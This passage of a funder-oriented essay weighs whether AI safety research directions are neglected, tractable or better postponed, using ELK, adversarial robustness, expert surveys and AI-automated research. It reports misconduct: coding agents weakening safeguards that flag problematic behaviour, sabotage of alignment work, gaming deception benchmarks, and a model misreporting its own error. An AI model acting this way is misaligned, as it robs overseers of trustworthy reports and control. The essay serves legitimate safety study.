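| 95% | 16% | 26% | 58% |

This discount would change the decision on the earlier grant for a test of hidden goals. That calculation used a factor of 0.60 to allow for other people's work. Replacing it with 0.38 lowers the grant's value from 0.6 units to 0.38, which is less than the 0.5 units from the best alternative. The grant is worth making only if the chance that others deliver in year 3 is below about 64 percent.

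Like the other probabilities in the chain, the chance that others succeed should be estimated on the assumption that the funder's own project would have succeeded. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is solvable, and that if it is, the funder will solve it and others have an 80 percent chance of doing so by year 3. The grant succeeds only if the problem is solvable, in which case the others' chance is 80 percent, so the grant still keeps 38 percent of its face value. Using their overall chance of 40 percent would wrongly raise that figure to 69 percent. This mistake is easy to make with difficult problems, because doubts about whether anyone can solve them make competition look less likely.

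The calculation also ignores what the other researchers would do with the time the grant saves them. The grant would be worth somewhat more if they moved to another safety problem, but their company might equally move them to product work. The funder can ask them what they would do, and should also ask whether anyone has been assigned to the problem and when they expect a result. A named team with a deadline is much better evidence that the work will be done anyway than a general argument about incentives.

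### Where the argument fails

Others may seem to be working on a topic when they aren't. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, so better reasoning raises the score. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. BBQ is also often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. A company can therefore report progress on bias without having worked on it.

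Similarly, a company may have a safeguard but not use it where it matters. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many times, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models that companies run privately. Two people's account doesn't show how common this is, but a funder should ask where a company uses a method as well as whether it has one. If developers don't use an existing method, more research may not help either, and the money might do more good if spent on getting them to adopt it.

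Work that stays unpublished can protect one company's models and nobody else's. Delaney and colleagues expect this to be common in robustness research, because a published defence may help attackers get round it. Suppose that others would deliver the result as before, but that it would stay inside a company responsible for 40 percent of the risk. If the funder would publish the result and every developer would use it, the grant keeps

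1 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 7/9 = 75 percent

of its face value, about twice as much as before. But secrecy can also hide the fact that several companies have already solved the problem, in which case the grant would buy very little. A funder who can't find any papers should therefore ask company researchers in confidence before assuming that the direction is empty.

Companies may also do only the easier work within a research direction. Research on human feedback is the most crowded category, with 39 percent of the papers in the 2024 count, but it ranges from RLHF, which improves today's products, to debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a person can judge questions too hard to judge alone. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods like RLHF, which pay off sooner and more reliably. A grant for debate may therefore fund mostly work that companies would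 not have done anyway, even though the category is crowded. The funder should define the intended result narrowly enough that a better product would not count as success.

It also matters who does safety evaluations. A company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass, and an outside tester that wants more business from the company may have the same reason. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should perhaps support evaluations however much companies spend on them. This doesn't justify every grant for evaluations, but a company's own test is a poor substitute for an independent one when the purpose is to check the company.

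Finally, others may do the work too late. The 38 percent assumes that every year of use is equally valuable. If all the harm would happen in year 2, others' work in year 3 would prevent none of it and the grant would keep its full value. If the harm would happen in year 8, the grant would matter only in the 20 percent of cases where nobody else delivers. Companies often have little reason to work on a danger before it appears in their products. Delaney and colleagues, for example, thought companies would study power-seeking more once models did it in worrying ways. Starting then may be soon enough if the early cases are mild and the research is quick, perhaps because AI systems do much of it. But if the research takes three years and serious harm follows the first warning within a year, a company that starts at the warning will finish at least two years too late.

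## Whether past failure shows that the problem is intractable

An important research direction that nobody else will cover can still deserve low investment, because its problem may be too hard. The usual evidence for this is that people have tried to solve the problem and failed, but such failures are weaker evidence than they seem when nobody knows how much work the problem should have taken.

### Updating on years of failure

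Cotton-Barratt examined problems whose difficulty we can't guess even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, people solve a problem once they have spent D resources on it, and get no benefit before then. If D is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between x and y, the chance that z resources are enough is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

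Suppose that a problem, if it is solvable, takes between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, then has a 25 percent chance of containing D. If researchers have already worked for 100 years without success, D must be above 100. The chance that the next 100 years are enough is

ln(200/100) / ln(10,000/100) ≈ 15 percent

But some problems have no solution. Suppose that the funder gave this a 30 percent chance before anybody started. A hundred years of failure were certain if the problem is insoluble and had a 50 percent chance if it isn't, so the 30 percent rises to

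0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent

The next 100 researcher-years therefore succeed with a chance of 0.54 × 0.15, or about 8 percent.

| Researcher-years without success | Chance that the problem is insoluble | Chance that the next 100 years solve it | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 46% | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.5% | 11% |

The value of 100 more years falls by a factor of about 14 from the top row to the bottom. Growing doubt that a solution exists accounts for a factor of only 1.7. The rest is because 100 years is a large addition to 10 but a small one to 1,000. Past failure therefore counts against a small grant much more than against a programme large enough to double all the work done so far.

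The chance for each doubling rises only because the example has an upper limit of 10,000 years, and each doubling brings that limit closer. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance if the problem is solvable. If a solvable problem could take up to a million years instead of 10,000, the 8 percent would fall to just under 5 percent.

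One hundred researcher-years cost $25 million at $250,000 each, the rate in the earlier grant for a test of hidden goals. A solution would have to be worth about 154 units to match an alternative that yields 0.5 units per $1 million, after allowing for adoption and for other people's work. A funder who ignored the chance that the problem is insoluble would require only 83 units.

The model assumes that people learn nothing from their work except that they haven't finished. Researchers often know more, for example that they are nowhere near an answer and won't find one this year. Cotton-Barratt thinks this simplification matters less than it seems, because extra work now also affects when people reach every later stage. Progress on parts of the problem can mislead too, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. If any solution would also need 1,000 years of routine work, failure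 after 100 years was certain and should not change the funder's mind.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an attempt fails, either the approach was wrong or the problem is hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) worked out how to search for a solution when nobody can tell which. In his model, a researcher can keep working on an existing approach or spend resources to come up with a new one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one succeeds sooner if the problem is easy.

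Suppose that an approach has a 50 percent chance of being valid and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Ten researcher-years on a valid approach succeed 80 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. After ten researcher-years without success, the chance that the approach is valid falls from 50 to 33 percent. If three other such approaches then fail as well, that chance rises to 40 percent, because the new failures suggest that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem even a valid approach usually fails at first.

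After the first failure, it is better to move on, because ten years on a new approach have a 22 percent chance of success, compared with 11 percent for ten more years on the old one. After four approaches have failed, the figures are 15 and 10 percent. Since new approaches take effort to find, it can eventually make sense to go back to an abandoned one. Wu shows that the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, whereas if the difficulty were known, a researcher would never return to an approach after leaving it. A list of failed approaches is therefore a poor reason to reject a proposal to revive one of them, particularly if each got only a short trial.

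Wu also models an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money and keeps only a share of the reward. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few approaches. If grant-funded researchers behave similarly, twenty years of work by one group may test one idea thoroughly but provide little evidence about whether the problem is tractable.

### Why people stopped

Often nobody has seriously tried to solve the problem, and the direction's reputation for being hopeless comes from a few online discussions. If so, the chance that the problem in the example is insoluble should stay at 30 percent.

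If a single group gave up after five researcher-years, its failure would raise the probability that the problem is intractable only from 30 to 34 percent. Why the group stopped matters more than how long it tried, because its members may have learned that the approach can't work or may have run out of money.

Past failure is stronger evidence of intractability when many groups tried independently and all stopped at the same obstacle. Most of the difficulty then probably lies in that obstacle, and progress elsewhere in the direction is worth little until someone gets past it. Knowing the obstacle also makes new proposals easier to judge, because an applicant who can't explain how the new idea deals with it will probably fail there too.

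A proof that a method cannot work is the strongest evidence, but only against the method it covers. The best-known case of people reading too much into such a proof comes from the history of neural networks. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a simple kind of network could compute. A single unit in this network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold t. It can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It would have to output yes when either input is on alone, so each weight must be above t. It would also have to output no when both inputs are off and the total is 0, so t can't be negative. The sum of the two weights is then also above t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

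A network with one more layer can do this easily, and researchers knew that at the time, but they had no good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they did not prove it. Many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and interest fell for more than a decade. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation, which today's AI models still use, could train networks with several layers. Computers were also far too slow, which contributed to the decline. But a funder in 1970 who asked which networks the proof covered would have seen that it did not cover the most promising ones.

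### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including things people can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, set it out in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that everything will look fine, even though it has information that the footage is no longer real. Developers can reward answers that seem right to them, but two very different models would earn that reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls them a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

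The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. If each proposal took two weeks, the contest amounted to about eight researcher-years. In the earlier example, that much failed work would raise the chance of insolubility only from 30 to 36 percent. ARC's staff and others, such as the research group EleutherAI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have also worked on the problem, but far fewer people have worked on it than on most of machine learning.

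*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system. The paper represents training as a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The system may learn to give its own best guess, or to give the answer that the developers would mark as correct. If the developers never make a mistake during training, both strategies get full marks.

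As with perceptrons, the theorem only counts against the methods it covers. It rules out guaranteeing honesty by rating a model's answers, but it doesn't apply to methods that use the model's internals or that only make honesty likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to train a model on judges of varying quality, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal judge were checking. The theorem means this can't be guaranteed to work, but it might still work most of the time. Earlier experiments give some reason for hope, because they found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct.

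ARC has reformulated the ELK question, so a funder who looked only for new work under that name might wrongly conclude that ARC had given up. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does, which might reveal when a familiar answer has an unfamiliar cause. It did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation when it wrote *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visitor's struggle to think of experiments on ELK that anyone could run on current models. By contrast, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that its newer framework has produced many concrete technical problems.

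*Returning to ARC*, by the centre's executive director, puts the chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. The plan assumes that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the result. The director thinks the history of mathematics and physics strongly supports the first assumption, because people have eventually explained essentially every such surprise, but gives the second less than even odds. That history may be a biased sample, since mathematicians tend to study patterns they have some hope of explaining. The director also sees a significant probability that, if the plan fails, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. A 10 percent chance is worth more to a funder if it can be tested that quickly than if it would take a decade to rule out.

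### Adversarial robustness

Work on adversarial robustness has a much longer record of failure. A 2013 paper showed that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier misidentify a picture, and researchers have since published thousands of papers on the problem. Many of the proposed defences were tested against existing attacks, then failed when somebody else designed an attack for that particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and broke six completely and one partly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

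This is a clear case of many independent attempts stopping at the same obstacle: the attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. If the field has spent 3,000 researcher-years on the problem, then under the model above, the next 100 have about a 0.6 percent chance of solving it completely.

But the model assigns no value to partial solutions, and partial robustness is useful. By 2024 the best classifiers withstood a strong standard attack on about 74 percent of the pictures in a common test set, compared with fewer than half in 2018. A funder should therefore turn down a proposal to end adversarial attacks unless it contains a new idea about attackers who adapt. A proposal to make attacks harder deserves more consideration, and the funder can judge it by how much harder past work has made them.

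### What 53 experts thought

Few people have tried to measure tractability across the whole field. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did so for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew. On a scale from 1 to 5, they said how far they agreed with two statements:

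- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow came first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. It was followed by evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, evaluations for deception, and monitoring of LLM agents. Respondents were optimistic overall, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability.

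The survey also lists areas that respondents considered important but less tractable at this scale:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| How LLMs reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
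| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data and models while in use | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker AI systems help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

Most of these are security engineering problems, and O'Brien and colleagues think they probably need larger programmes over several years. None of the scores means that a problem can't be solved. At $250,000 per researcher-year, $10 million buys 40 researcher-years. In the earlier example, 40 more years of work after 100 years of failure would have a 4 percent chance of success. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably score the problem low on tractability and still think it more likely than not that a solution exists.

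Theory ranked poorly, with theoretical work on how neural networks learn taking the bottom three places. One of these areas, double descent, concerns why very large networks can perform better on new data than medium-sized ones. Raters gave it 3.33 for tractability, slightly more than ELK, but only 2.00 for importance. It ranked low because they thought it would not matter, so its rank is not evidence that theory is intractable. Agent foundations and formal verification did somewhat better, and the theory of evaluation came 24th out of the 76 areas with enough ratings.

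Too few people rated each area to support precise comparisons. No area had more than 16 raters, many had three or four, and 29 had too few to be ranked. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, an average of four ratings has a standard error of half a point, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. Robustness to adversarial perturbations ranked 65th, with 3.25 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, but its four raters can hardly represent a field with thousands of papers. Respondents may also have favoured their own areas, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous.

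Averages can also hide strong disagreement. Twelve people rated the tractability of verifiable and robust AI architectures, with an average of 3.33 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. On a five-point scale, that means several raters thought $10 million would achieve a lot and several thought it would achieve almost nothing. A funder would learn more from asking one rater on each side to explain their score than from the average.

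### Irregular's ranking

The security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND ranked 68 possible projects in AI security. As Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Priorities*, 14 workshop participants scored the projects' importance, seven other experts scored the effort required, and researchers counted existing efforts in each area. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

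In the survey, most of the projects rated highest for importance scored poorly on cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies ranked first for importance with 46.9 but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing scored 42.7 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project, an online collection of security resources, scored 2.29 on that measure and 8.75 for importance. Before Gekker and colleagues merged similar projects, only two were in the top ten on both measures. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (Irregular, 2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

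The two studies therefore agree that some important security problems are too big for a small grant. But a low score in Irregular's ranking can mean that a project is hard or that many people are already working on it. The ranking divides by the number of existing efforts, which resembles Cotton-Barratt's formula, in which the chance of success from one more unit of work falls roughly in proportion to the work already done. This version is crude because it counts a small team and a national programme equally. It also ignores what those efforts achieved, so ten projects that are close to finishing lower the score as much as ten that have failed at the same obstacle.

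The importance scores are also sensitive to individual ratings. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. If one of the 14 participants changes a 4 to a 5, a project's average rises by more than 6 points, while fewer than 12 points separate the first project from the tenth. Irregular, whose staff helped design the method, also has a commercial interest because it sells the red-teaming and security assessments that the paper recommends. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. A funder can still use the ranking to find projects that experts consider important and hard, but should not rely on the order.

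### Why human failure is now weaker evidence

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A funder who judged tractability by how many talented people had failed would have considered the Riemann hypothesis one of the least tractable problems.

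A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The refutation is even more relevant to the question of failed effort, because nobody had proved the hypothesis and computer scientists believed it largely because decades of work had not produced a faster algorithm. They used it to argue that many other problems were hard, but their failure to find a faster algorithm turned out to reflect the limits of their search.

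Human failure is weaker evidence that a problem is intractable when AI can work on it, because AI can do far more work than a small field of researchers and may try approaches that people would not. In the earlier example, another 100 researcher-years had an 8 percent chance of success. If AI agents could do the equivalent of 900 researcher-years at an affordable price, the greater amount of work alone would raise the chance to 27 percent.

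These results are a selected sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the ones they don't. Models haven't solved P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If a strong model has worked on a well-defined problem for weeks and found nothing, that may now be a better reason for pessimism than the fact that a research group gave up on it in 2022.

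### Which alignment problems a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis both have exact statements, and a computer can check a proof of either. A model can therefore make any number of wrong attempts with little harm, and people can trust a correct proof without understanding how the model found it. Few alignment problems can be stated and checked this way, although parts of some can.

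*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods of estimating the outputs of neural networks with random weights. A computer can score each method by comparing its estimates with the network's actual outputs. *Returning to ARC* reports that LLMs can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. Earlier failures by people are therefore weak evidence that this part of the research is intractable. However, the scores can't show whether the same methods will explain large trained models, or whether such explanations would make those models safe.

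Benchmarks provide a weaker kind of check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents were able to outperform experienced researchers at reducing ten alignment failures because public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception and sycophancy. But a model can score well on a deception benchmark by recognising the test rather than by being honest, so AI may raise benchmark scores quickly while making little progress on the underlying problem.

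In adversarial robustness, a computer can easily check whether an attack works, but it usually can't check that a defence stops every attack. The exceptions are defences with a proof, though these proofs usually cover only a narrow range of attacks. AI should therefore speed up the search for attacks more than the search for defences, so past failures to find a lasting defence are still considerable evidence that the problem is intractable.

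ELK is the hardest case, because the problem only arises where people can't check the answer. Researchers can test a method on facts that they know and the method doesn't use, but a human simulator might pass that test. A computer could check the proof of Friedl and colleagues' theorem, but that wouldn't show that their definition of honesty is the right one. Deciding what to prove is conceptual work, and ARC's director warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. A funder should therefore give much less weight to years of human failure on a lemma or an algorithm than to years of failure to find the right definition.

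## Whether the work is better done later

If AI will soon do research that now takes people years, it may make sense to delay funding even a tractable direction. A funder who waits still plans to pay for the work, but expects the same money to buy more of it later. The risk is that the danger arrives before the research is finished.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His reason for waiting is "nearsightedness": the further away a danger is, the less people know about its form and how to tackle it. Somebody who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind was more dangerous, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord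 thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

He also gives four reasons to start early. If a field is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner does more good. Training is useful for longer if people get it early in their careers. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast can collapse or lose its values. Finally, some research has stages that must be done in order. Ord was least sure about the last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested that a head start of at most a couple of years was enough.

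He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on steering, training and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. But he assumed that 25 to 35 years were left, based on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040. If Jurkovic is right that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, only a couple of years are left, and a student who starts a doctorate now will finish too late. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, because researchers can now experiment on AI systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work. Some should therefore prepare for an early date and others for a late one.

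Ord made an exception for early research that helps with steering or growth, for example by showing whether a risk is credible or by attracting academics. A commenter on his essay added that interesting research, rather than talk about research, attracts people who want to do it. The first grants in a small direction may therefore be worth making even if their results will soon be out of date, as long as the grants train people the direction will need later.

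### When waiting wins

Suppose that a result is worth $10 million. It costs $4 million now or $1 million in two years, and it is worthless if the need for it arrives first. Starting now yields 10 − 4, or $6 million. A funder who waits spends nothing if the need comes early, so if q is the chance of that, waiting yields

(1 − q) × (10 − 1)

million dollars on average. This is more than 6 if q is below one third. For any result worth V that costs c₁ now and c₂ later, waiting wins if

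q < (c₁ − c₂) / (V − c₂)

If the yearly risk is constant, a one-third chance that the need arrives within two years means a risk of about 18 percent a year and a median arrival time of 3.4 years. Someone who accepts Jurkovic's forecast and expects the need to come with superintelligence should therefore start now. Waiting is better for someone who puts the median ten years away, because the chance that the need arrives within two years (q) is then only 13 percent.

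The break-even chance depends more on what the result is worth than on how cheap it will become:

| Value of the result | Costs $3 million later | Costs $2 million later | Costs $1 million later | Free later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| $10 million | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| $40 million | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

*Chance of early need below which waiting is better, if the work costs $4 million now.*

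Waiting can save at most the $4 million, even if AI will later do the work for free. It therefore makes the most sense for a result that is barely worth its present cost, and little sense for a very valuable one.

Better knowledge can justify waiting even if the work never gets cheaper. Suppose the work costs $4 million, and the result is worth $20 million if future AI systems are of the right kind and nothing otherwise. The funder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will be, and will know in two years. Starting now yields $6 million on average. Waiting yields 0.5 × (20 − 4), or $8 million, if the need doesn't come early, because the funder no longer pays for a useless result. If the need does come early, waiting yields nothing. Waiting is therefore better if q, the chance that the need comes early, is below 25 percent. If the cost also falls to $1 million, that threshold rises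 to 37 percent.

A reader of Ord's essay argued that early dates deserve more weight if the field is growing, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and each contribution will matter more. If the result in the original example were worth $20 million when the need came early and $10 million otherwise, waiting would be better only if q were below 16 percent.

These figures assume that the work takes no time, which is a serious error if it has to be done in stages. Suppose it takes two years whenever it starts, and the need has a 5 percent chance of arriving in the first two years and a 50 percent chance of arriving in the two years after that. A funder who starts now has the result in time in 95 percent of cases and gains $5.5 million on average, while one who waits two years has it in time in only 45 percent and gains about $3.6 million. A funder who looked only at the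 first two years would miss this difference and wait. Because the decision depends on when the work would finish, an advocate should say which steps can't run in parallel and how long each takes.

A slowdown in AI development would also affect whether it is better to wait. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. If companies did slow down, the research would probably be needed later, which favours waiting, but the AI systems expected to make it easier would probably arrive later too.

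### How much research AI now does

Whether the cost falls from $4 million to $1 million depends mostly on what AI will be able to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks from staff without human help. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varies with the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better models.

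This help is expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the $250,000 per researcher-year in the earlier examples, a person costs about $1,000 per working day. A nonprofit that gave its staff as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would pay about $600,000 a year per person on top of salaries. Its staff would have to do more than three times as much work before the cost per result fell.

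The rest of the evidence also concerns AI development in general. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs. By the company's count, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

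None of these figures measures how much alignment research AI does. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, but the company attributes this to new hires, staff who moved into safety and the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The best direct evidence is still Anthropic's experiment in which agents did better than experienced researchers at reducing ten alignment failures, all of which a benchmark could measure.

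The parts of a project that AI can't do limit how much AI can lower the project's cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* warns that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. If AI makes half of a $4 million project ten times cheaper and the cost of the other half stays the same, the project still costs $2.2 million. Waiting is then better only if the chance of needing the work early is below 23 percent, rather than 33 percent. For the cost to fall to $1 million, AI would have to take over at least three quarters of the work, even if it did that part for free.

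### Where AI researchers still fall short

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own work and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that need judgement. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment and set the token budget (the amount of text the tested models could produce) too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a mistake in the set-up.

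The newer models in the November round had similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI check AI research.

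OpenAI's own staff have similar complaints. In interviews reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that the weaknesses Epoch found will last two years. It will also be hard to tell when those weaknesses are gone, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

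### Which problems people can leave to AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what happens if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. It accepts that many of the resulting problems can be left to more capable AI, which would handle them better. But some problems will arrive before that AI does, and the chance to act on others will disappear early. For instance, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it.

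Much of alignment can't wait for such help, because people need some reason to trust an AI system before they leave an important problem to it. But they may not have to solve all of alignment first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that there is a real chance of building AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and is safe enough to use. Such AI could then help align its more capable successors. He considers this very important because human researchers may be too slow on their own.

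Carlsmith also describes how the plan could fail. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. AI systems with goals of their own may deliberately do poor work or sabotage the research. Developers may also give the work too little time or computing power. The worry about sabotage now looks plausible. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, though an agent can do this kind of damage without scheming.

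If Carlsmith is right, two kinds of work should not wait. One is research on whether people can trust AIs that do research, including how to catch sabotage, because it has to be ready before the automated work begins. The other is work that AI will be slow to do well. A funder can more safely postpone large experiments with clear measures of success.

### Why conceptual work may be the worst to postpone

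Conceptual work in alignment includes deciding what honesty means for an AI system and which failures a safety argument has to rule out. Carlsmith thinks AI will be harder to use safely for this work than for experimental research, because neither experiments nor formal proofs can easily settle whether an answer is right. Developers also have less to train on, since they can't reward a model for good conceptual work if they don't recognise it.

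Mistakes in mathematics can be found much faster. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Nobody could expect to find a mistake in a definition of honesty that quickly, and other researchers might build on the definition for years.

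This makes the later price misleading. In the $10 million example, suppose the need will certainly not arrive early, and in two years AI will produce an answer for $1 million that has only a 60 percent chance of being right and that nobody can check. Waiting then yields an expected 0.6 × 10 − 1, or $5 million, which is less than the $6 million from starting now. If people would rely on a wrong answer and lose $5 million as a result, waiting yields only $3 million. If the answer could be checked, the funder could discard wrong answers and try again.

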